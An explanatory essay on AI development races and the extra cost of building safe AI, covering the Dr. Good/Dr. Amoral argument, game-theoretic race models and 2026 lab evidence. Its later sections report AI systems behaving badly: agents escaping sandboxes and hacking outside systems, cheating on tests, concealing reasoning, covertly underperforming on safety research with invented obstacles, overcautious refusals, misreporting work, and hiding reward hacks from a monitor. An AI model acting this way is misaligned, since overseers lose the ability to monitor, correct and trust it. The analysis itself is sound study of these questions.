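# Race dynamics when safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI

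## The argument and where it came from

If a safe advanced AI takes more time, money or skill to build than an unsafe one, careless developers who skip the safety work will tend to finish first. This gives careful developers a reason to become less careful. The careless developers' advantage grows if careful ones publish their methods, because the careless can then build on that work. People worried about advanced AI have made this argument since at least 2015. It bears on whether laboratories should publish their findings, and on whether a company that cares about safety should join a race or try to slow it.

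Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though the exact threshold varies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as most cognitive work, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast (or hard) takeoff lasts days to months, too short a time for others to respond.

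Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The difficulty gap is the extra time, compute or skill that developers need to build a safe AI instead of an equally capable unsafe one, or the performance they lose by making it safe. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A developer that releases open weights puts those numbers online, so anyone with enough hardware can run or change the model.

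### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The best-known form of the argument dates from December 2015, when Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, announced the founding of OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that would make its work available to everyone. They told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs controlled by many people would be safer than a single AI. Levy asked whether this would also empower someone like Dr. Evil.

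Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, appeared on 17 December as a reply. Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain, because asking who will use a superintelligence assumes that somebody can control it, and he doubted that anybody would. He proposed Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good is anyone who understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and who will test and adjust their AI until they are confident in it. (The name also refers to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Alexander quotes.) Dr. Amoral is anyone who does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Humanity gets an AI that protects human values if Dr. Good finishes first, and one with no concern for humans if Dr. Amoral does.

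Dr. Amoral has the advantage because building an AI is quicker without spending years testing how it will behave. He could be a well-meaning researcher who has looked at the evidence and sincerely concluded that the danger is small, so his type is probably much more common than Dr. Evil.

Dr. Amoral would therefore win a fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, whose lead (the time by which the foremost developer is ahead of the next one) would leave time for testing. Publishing research can remove that lead. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out the basic principles of AI and puts its findings on the internet, but holds off building a superintelligence until the safety work is complete. Dr. Amoral downloads the findings, loads them onto a supercomputer and switches it on. Dr. Good no longer has a lead, and the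 most careless person now sets the pace for everyone.

Alexander saw some value in openness. If AI improves slowly and people can control it easily, publication keeps any single company from gaining too much power by being the only one to have AI. But he objected that the founders were guarding against a monopoly by accepting a higher risk of extinction. Private conversations with people in the field had also given him the impression that competition was heating up, so OpenAI looked to him like an act of desperation, a gamble by some Dr. Good on getting far enough ahead to have time for a little safety work. The evidence for that impression is limited to those conversations, though Musk's later account fits part of it. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported Musk's testimony that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which in his view then had all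 the money, computers and talent.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

Musk received the essay from a competitor, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis wrote to congratulate Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might well increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious points and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

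Hassabis sent the email at 8:12 in the morning, Pacific time, and Musk forwarded it to his OpenAI colleagues at 8:18. Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's research director, answered at 9:06, and Musk replied only "Yup" at 9:11. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduces the thread from court records in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). The headers use three different time zones, so without conversion, Musk appears to have forwarded the email two hours before Hassabis sent it.

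Sutskever began by summarising the essay in one sentence. If a hard takeoff occurs and "a safe AI is harder to build than an ...", then a laboratory that open-sources everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI that goes through the hard takeoff. He neither asserted nor disputed that these two conditions would hold. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and did not oblige the laboratory to share its science. He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, which he said would help with recruitment.

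About three weeks after the launch, Musk and Sutskever agreed in private that openness was provisional. Their agreement became public after Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of having become, in effect, a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) replied with a post quoting Sutskever's lines about being less open and Musk's "Yup" as evidence that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI. Hassabis's name was blacked out in early copies of the thread but is visible in the version from the 2026 trial. The jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026). The verdict has no bearing on whether the argument is sound, as the judge had told the lawyers at the outset that the safety of AI was not on trial.

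### The premises

Sutskever's sentence contains four premises:

1. Takeoff is fast.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. Published methods reach careless developers.
4. At least one careless developer has enough hardware to use them.

The conclusion is that publishing the methods makes a catastrophe more likely.

The sentence also relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that an unsafe superintelligence would be a catastrophe, not merely a faulty product. Alexander argued for this separately, on the grounds that computers do what their programmers tell them, which is often not what the programmers meant, and that an AI more capable than its makers might prevent them from patching it. The second is that publication helps the careless more than the careful, and that the careless would not soon have found the same methods by themselves. Publication raises the risk only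 if both of these are true.

The premises are also not fully independent, because a fast takeoff would itself widen the gap in difficulty between building safe and unsafe AGI. As Alexander pointed out, good behaviour in an AI about as clever as a cow is weak evidence of how it will behave once it is superhuman and has many more ways to cause trouble. A developer can test at each level of capability if progress is slow, but if it is fast, nearly all the testing has to happen beforehand, on a system much weaker than the superhuman one.

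In 2015 Alexander assumed, without further comment, that Dr. Amoral had a supercomputer. By early 2017, according to OpenAI, its founders had concluded that AGI would need vast quantities of compute and therefore billions of dollars a year. If they were right, the pace is set by the most careless of the few who can pay for the data centres, rather than by the most careless person in the world, and those few are more visible. But developers now also publish open weights. Alexander was worried about findings and designs, which somebody still has to turn into a working AI, whereas open weights are a working AI whose expensive training is already done. Someone who could never afford to train such a model may well be able to run or modify one. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

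### Which conclusions need which premises

The emails are about openness, but people also use them to argue that rivalry pushes developers to cut corners whether or not anyone publishes. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which competition drives rivals to reduce safety precautions step by step to gain an advantage. That conclusion requires much weaker assumptions than Sutskever's, namely that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and that there is a prize for coming first.

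A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test their AI fully or skip the tests. Finishing first is worth 10. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to finish first, so each can expect 5 before any harm is counted. If only one skips the tests, that developer always finishes first because of the difficulty gap. If the winner's AI is untested, it may go wrong, and the expected harm to each developer is 3. A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

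| | B tests fully | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| **A skips the tests** | 7, −3 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. If B skips, A gets −3 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2 each when they could have had 5. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains as a set of choices in which nobody would have benefited from changing their own move alone. A would prefer to be in the top left cell, where both test, but cannot get there without B.

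The order of the four payoffs (7, 5, 2, −3) makes this a prisoner's dilemma. An older edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines the game by that order, with the highest payoff for defecting against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested the game by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Developers racing to AGI may get only one round, with no later chance to retaliate against a rival that cheated.

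The argument needs both the difficulty gap and the prize for finishing first. Without the gap, tests take no time, and each developer has an even chance of winning whether or not it runs them. A developer who skips them against a careful rival then wins half the time and causes the harm of 3 half the time, for an expected payoff of 3.5, compared with 5 for testing. Without the prize, each developer gets 5 regardless of who finishes first, and skipping the tests against a careful rival lowers that payoff to 2.

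The result also depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is 6 instead of 3, a developer that skips testing against a rival that tests gets only 4, and "both test" also becomes an equilibrium. "Both skip" remains one, because if the rival skips, a developer gets −6 by testing and −1 by skipping. Each developer's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the court in Musk's case that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else. Russell was a paid expert witness for Musk's side, and nobody can check his forecast in advance. But developers' belief in this advantage is enough to start a race, and some of them behave as if they believe in it. According to AP, the judge remarked that Musk was himself creating a company in the very field whose risks he was warning about.

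The case against openness needs more, and so does the case against giving many people large amounts of compute.

| Premise | Rivals cut corners | Openness raises the risk | Broad compute raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for coming first | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Difficulty gap | needed | needed | needed |
| Fast takeoff | not needed | needed | needed |
| Methods reach careless developers | not needed | needed | needed |
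| A careless developer has the hardware | not needed | needed | needed |

Without a difficulty gap, people who download the methods have no reason to leave out the safety, and only malicious people remain a worry. If the methods never reach a careless developer, or reach only careless developers who lack the hardware to run them, publication gives no dangerous person anything they can use. If takeoff is slow, the careless developer's AI is one of many similarly capable systems, and other people have time to notice that something is wrong with it. The case against broad access to compute rests on the same premises, except that the methods are already public and the new hardware lets a careless developer use them. Neither case depends on the prize, because Dr. Amoral would be just as dangerous if he were acting out of curiosity.

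Sutskever's remedy therefore addresses only part of the problem. A laboratory that stops publishing keeps its methods from Dr. Amoral, at least for a while, but safe AGI is still harder to build than unsafe AGI, and the prize is just as large. Laboratories that published nothing could still race each other, with OpenAI among them. Alexander mostly compared a world with fast takeoff and AI that is hard to control to one with slow takeoff and AI that is easy to control. He said little about a world in which progress is gradual but making AI safe still takes much more work. In that world, the argument against openness is much weaker, but the pressure to cut corners is just as strong.

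## What it means for safe AI to be harder to build

Every version of the argument assumes that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI, but people who disagree about how much harder are often thinking of different difficulties. Some mean the months a laboratory spends on testing, some mean a chatbot that refuses harmless requests, and some mean a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. A developer can overcome some of these difficulties by spending more money, but not others, so they affect a race differently.

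Researchers usually call the gap the alignment tax, though *What is an alignment tax?* points out that they don't only mean money. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who discussed the subject in his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*, distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by speeding up work on algorithms that are easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align.

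### An exact definition

The gap depends on how capable and how safe the AI must be. Suppose the safety standard is at most a 1% chance that the AI escapes its developer's control. Let U be the shortest time a developer would need to build an AI of the chosen capability with no safety requirement. Let S be the shortest time the same developer, with the same knowledge and hardware, would need to build one that also meets the standard. The gap in time is S − U, and the gaps in compute and money are defined the same way.

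The gap between S and U therefore depends on the safety standard. A stricter standard can raise S but not lower it, and it doesn't change U. The gap may also be very different for a chatbot than for a superintelligence.

Defined this way, the gap can be zero but never negative. A developer with no safety requirement can still build the safe AI if that is quickest, so U is never more than S. Researchers sometimes report a negative alignment tax, but they are comparing an aligned model with one particular unaligned model, which might not be the best option available to such a developer.

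### Time, compute, performance and knowledge

Jan Leike, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, divided the cost into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

A performance tax is whatever the aligned model does worse than the unaligned one. Leike suggested expressing it as the extra compute the aligned model needs, when it is running, to catch up. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, it uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one attempt on the rest, its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts per task, which is a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, but that counts the first of the four attempts as extra.)

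A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, including compute, researchers' time, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model, trained only to predict text, into one aligned well enough to release.

More money can't eliminate all of that calendar time, because many of the steps have to happen in order. In the method that Leike describes, the developer collects example answers and trains the model on them. The developer then collects people's comparisons of the model's new answers, trains a second model to predict those comparisons, and uses the predictions as a reward for the first model. People then evaluate the result, and hiring more evaluators doesn't let them start before the model is trained. The process does get faster with practice. Leike's team needed about nine months to do this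 for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, but by the time of the essay could produce a pretty good model within three months by reusing data and code.

A lack of knowledge also makes safe AGI harder to build. Leike counts the whole research community's work on alignment as part of the development tax on AGI, but spending more doesn't reliably produce new ideas. Leike also warned that the methods of 2022 would stop working once models took on tasks too hard for people to judge.

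OpenAI's recent research gives mixed evidence of how much developers know about aligning AI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside its training. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in an essay that AIs can fail to apply the values they learned in training to new situations, and that it can be hard to be sure how they will act.

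### How each cost affects a race

Suppose a careful developer is eight months ahead of a careless one. The careless developer finishes in month 24 of a short race or month 48 of a long one. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows when the careful developer finishes.

| Cost of safety | Short race (rival finishes in month 24) | Long race (rival finishes in month 48) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 40 |
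| Fixed delay of 6 months | 22 | 46 |
| 25% more time | 20 | 50 |
| Unsolved problem | never | never |

If safety adds a fixed delay, the careful developer wins only if its lead is longer than the delay. It wins both races here with two months to spare, and would lose both if its lead shrank to five months. A proportional delay grows with the length of the project, so the same eight-month lead is enough in the short race but not in the long one. If safety requires proportionally more compute instead of more time, a richer developer can make up the difference. A developer that needs 20% more compute for safety can keep pace with a careless rival if it has 20% more compute available.

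If no one knows how to make AI safe, a careful developer can only build unsafe AI or stop, however long its lead. A somewhat larger budget or longer lead helps only if it produces the missing idea. With that idea, safe AI might suddenly go from seeming impossible to needing a finite amount of extra time and money. If the discoverer publishes it, the same becomes true for every developer.

Leike made a similar distinction for alignment research done by AIs. Each new generation of AI might need a certain amount of alignment work. Suppose this work would cost 1% as much as developing the new generation, but the AIs safe enough to do it are so inefficient that they add a tax of 1,000%. The total is then 11% of the development cost, which a developer could plausibly afford. Alternatively, researchers might need to find one solution that works at every level of capability. Humanity would then only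 have to raise enough money to find it in time, so a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be tolerable. In a commercial market, by contrast, Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can switch suppliers so easily.

### The case that the gap is large

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, made the best-known estimate of how much time alignment adds in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). He compares two projects with access to the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He claims that the careful project normally takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

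The claim is that a careful project needs at least 50% more time than a careless one, or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project takes two years, the careful one needs at least three, and if the careless project takes six, the careful one needs at least eight. The two figures are equal when the careless project takes four years. The claim is modest in one respect, because it counts a project as safe even if its chance of failure is almost 75%. Few people would call that safe, and a stricter standard would make the gap larger.

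Much of the argument rests on comparisons with other fields. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs extraordinary checking. NASA has produced nearly bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons take longer to operate on a patient than they would on a large plant if killing it one time in ten were acceptable. In each case, people need something to work the first time in conditions they cannot fully test beforehand, and Yudkowsky thinks it is ordinary for that to take 50% more development time.

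Yudkowsky also lists reasons specific to AI. Careful programmers have to build extra parts for monitoring, possibly including a separate AI to inspect the first one. They can't let the AI improve itself freely, so they have to do by hand the work that a careless team would leave to the AI. If people have to approve the AI's major actions, the work can't go faster than they can approve them. A careful team also stops to investigate when something strange happens, instead of trying patches until the system seems to run. Since nobody knows in advance which part will fail, the team has to strengthen all of them. Yudkowsky compares this to the Space Shuttle, whose engineers had no way of knowing that the O-rings would be the part to behave unexpectedly.

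The engineering comparisons show that strict safety requirements often add a lot of money, effort or time to a project, but they give weaker support for the particular number. Yudkowsky picked cases where safety added a lot, and several of them concern money or effort, which a developer can sometimes increase without taking longer. The argument also assumes that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal and that aligning it is not trivial. Yudkowsky was writing for people who already accepted both assumptions and still doubted the delay. Comparisons with projects like the Space Shuttle will not persuade someone who thinks ordinary training produces good behaviour with almost no extra work.

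### The case that the gap is small

Customers pay for AI that does what they ask, so developers have a commercial reason to do some alignment work. The standard example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on human feedback to follow instructions. According to Leike, people on average significantly preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when the raw model had worked examples in its prompt. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

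There was some performance tax, since InstructGPT's first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and question answering. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. But InstructGPT was much better by the measure customers cared about, because a raw language model just continues text, whether or not that helps the user.

But even a careless developer wouldn't sell the raw model. Other developers adopted the same kind of training, and Leike mentions DeepMind's Sparrow, Anthropic's assistant and OpenAI's own ChatGPT. Dr. Amoral would also train his AI to follow instructions, because it sells better. The cost of that training is in both U and S, so it doesn't add to the gap between them. The gap includes only the cost of safety that customers don't ask for or can't see.

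This remainder can reduce a developer's market share. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with safety restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and gained more users. Leike calls this a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

The best recent evidence for a small gap comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and which is both more capable and better behaved than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares the two models on very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, and Astra still solved some of the exercises honestly. When tested with requests meant to trick them into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%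 and Sol refused 59%.

Astra did worse on other tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI itself said that Astra was more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning, as Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. At the launch, Pachocki warned that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment.

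### What OpenAI paid in 2026

OpenAI has reported how much time and compute some of its safety measures took. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored.

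The two-week pause was a fixed delay, while the monitoring takes resources in proportion to use. Safety also reduced performance. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

These figures are small beside Yudkowsky's. Two weeks is less than half the time between OpenAI's releases of Sol in July and Astra in early September, and developing a model takes longer than that. However, the figures measure what OpenAI gave up, which may be less than safety requires. The first pause did not prevent an incident on 20 September, when another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to be working offline during training, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation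 and some other uses of its most powerful models for a second time.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. According to Mint, the new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an AI that both finishes the job and stays within its instructions, so commercial demand favours both persistence and safety.

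GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for the release, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. If GPT-6.2 is what OpenAI would otherwise have released as GPT-6.1, the decision delayed the release by a matter of weeks. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

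### When the AI does the safety research

Laboratories increasingly use AI for research. If the AI is worse at safety research than at other work, safety research falls behind and the gap in difficulty between building safe and unsafe AI grows. OpenAI found such a difference in GPT-6 Astra and published the results in November 2026 as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the report. Staff had noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. One project stalled for days until the researchers switched to another model.

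To test this, OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. The researchers graded Astra's work against a checklist it could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no difference.

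Open refusals explain only a little of the difference, which was still 5 percentage points without them. It was 4.7 points when the researchers also left out runs in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help, and fell to 0.75 points only when they left out every run with even a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful increased the difference by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation. Much safety research looks dangerous on the surface because it includes tasks such as training a model to evade monitoring. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

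At 10% against 16%, a laboratory would need roughly 1.6 times as many attempts to get the same amount of safety work done, if each attempt added equally. That is a tax of 60%, far below the tenfold tax that Leike thought automated alignment research might bear. The concealment could do more harm, because a researcher who doesn't know that the AI is holding back may conclude that a good idea has failed, and extra compute won't correct the mistake. But the problem may be specific to one model. The difference was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew as the training continued. It also disappeared when researchers subtracted the changes that one set of training data had made to the finished model, although they could not establish that this data was the cause.

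### Looking safe is cheaper

Commercial demand can only close the part of the gap that customers notice. An experiment at Google shows how much a model's behaviour can differ from how it appears. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

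Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

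This was one small run, and it didn't lead to a product. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Google's policy of avoiding training models directly against its monitors, so that the monitors stay useful. A less careful developer could train against its monitors and get a model that looks better for less effort. Buyers who can't tell the difference would then have no reason to pay for a model that is actually better.

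### Believing in the gap

Developers act on how much harder they think safe AI is to build, and they may be wrong. Suppose testing would not slow down either developer in the earlier example, but both believe it would. They still skip the tests and get a payoff of 2 each, when they could have tested and got 5 each. Publishing good evidence that safe AI is only slightly harder to build could change the outcome without making AI any easier to align.

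A developer can make the opposite mistake even without rivals. If it thinks a few easy measures are enough, it sees no gap in difficulty between safe and unsafe AGI, and it feels no pressure to cut corners because it doesn't think it is cutting any. A well-meaning Dr. Amoral is in this position, and telling him that safety is easy would only reinforce his plans.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. A company that wants its rivals to slow down too has an interest in saying this, so the statement is better evidence of what OpenAI wants people to believe than of how far the pause set it back. Governments, too, can act on mistaken beliefs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,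 2026) argues that many Americans already see a race with China to AGI, although China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. It also warns that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

### How to measure it

The direct way to measure the gap is to have two equally good teams develop models from the same starting point, with access to the same compute. One team tries only to reach a chosen level of capability. The other must reach that level and also meet a safety standard agreed beforehand. The gap is the difference in their finishing dates and in the compute they used. If the safe model never quite reaches the chosen level, Leike's method converts the shortfall into a percentage of extra running cost. The first team should be free to use any alignment method that helps it. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat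 the InstructGPT comparison and understate the gap.

One such pair would measure the gap for one generation of models. Repeating the experiment over several generations would show how the gap changes, which matters more. A delay of one month each time would suggest that safety adds a fixed amount of time, while a delay that grew in proportion to development time would suggest that it adds a fixed percentage. If the careful team could not meet the standard at all for some generation, researchers would have found where the unsolved problem begins.

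Nobody has published an experiment like this on a frontier model. It would be expensive and require deliberately building a capable AI with no concern for safety, so researchers would have to start with weaker models. Developers could more easily publish what they already know, such as how many days each safety requirement delayed a release and what share of their compute and staff goes to safety. OpenAI has partly done this with its 20% figure for monitoring.

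Checking that the safe model really is safe would be harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks found failures that the company's tests had missed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. The result would be more trustworthy if outside testers used methods that neither team had seen, especially if they examined what the models did as well as what the models wrote about it. Even outside testers could not confirm beforehand that a superintelligence met the standard, so a careful developer would have to decide how much time to spend without knowing how much was enough.

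## How rivalry leads teams to cut corners

How much safety a developer settles for depends partly on who it is racing. In the earlier example, developers A and B could only test fully or not at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety in between and works out which level a self-interested team would pick. The paper began as a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Many later models of AI races build on it.

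### The model

Suppose n teams are racing to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

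Enmity is what a team loses if a rival succeeds in its place, divided by what it loses if a disaster happens instead of its own success. A team that values winning at 10, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −90 has an enmity of 10/100, or 0.1. So enmity can be low because the teams don't much mind a rival succeeding, or because they all think a disaster would be terrible.

The parameter µ reflects the difficulty gap. Suppose complete safety takes 12 months, and differences in capability would spread the teams' finishing dates over another 12 months. Then µ is 12/12 = 1, and skipping safety altogether saves a team 12 months, as much as the gap between the strongest possible team and the weakest. If complete safety takes only 6 months, µ is 12/6 = 2, and skipping it saves half as much time. A low µ therefore represents a large difficulty gap, since cutting corners saves a lot of time.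 *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets µ in much the same way, as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. But µ can also be low because the teams are closely matched.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Teams knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

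All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety, s, at the Nash equilibrium. To find s, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. The team now wins the races that it would have lost by less than ε. The probability of such a near miss is about ε/µ, however many rivals there are.
2. Each of these extra wins is worth s to the team, when a rival's win would have been worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ.
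3. The team would have won 1/n of the races anyway, and in those its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

At the equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If µ is en or more, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of s = 0.5. If both teams started at complete safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time and expect 0.54, so each team has a reason to cut. When both are at 0.5, each expects only 0.25, but neither gains by changing its safety alone. Cutting to 0.4 would give a team 0.238, and rising to 0.6 would give it 0.243. Half of these races end in disaster, although both teams would have preferred that they both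 stay at complete safety.

### When teams know where they stand

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team can afford more safety because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team can win only if its rivals are weak too, and then every bit of speed counts. The same balancing of gains and losses gives s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is

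1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when it is higher. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3, and two races in three end in disaster.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up has to set its own safety at s − Δ to overtake. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when s is Δ/e or less, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is higher, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) is added to account for races in which the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe.

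The table gives the chance of disaster in each case.

| Teams (n) | µ | Enmity (e) | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
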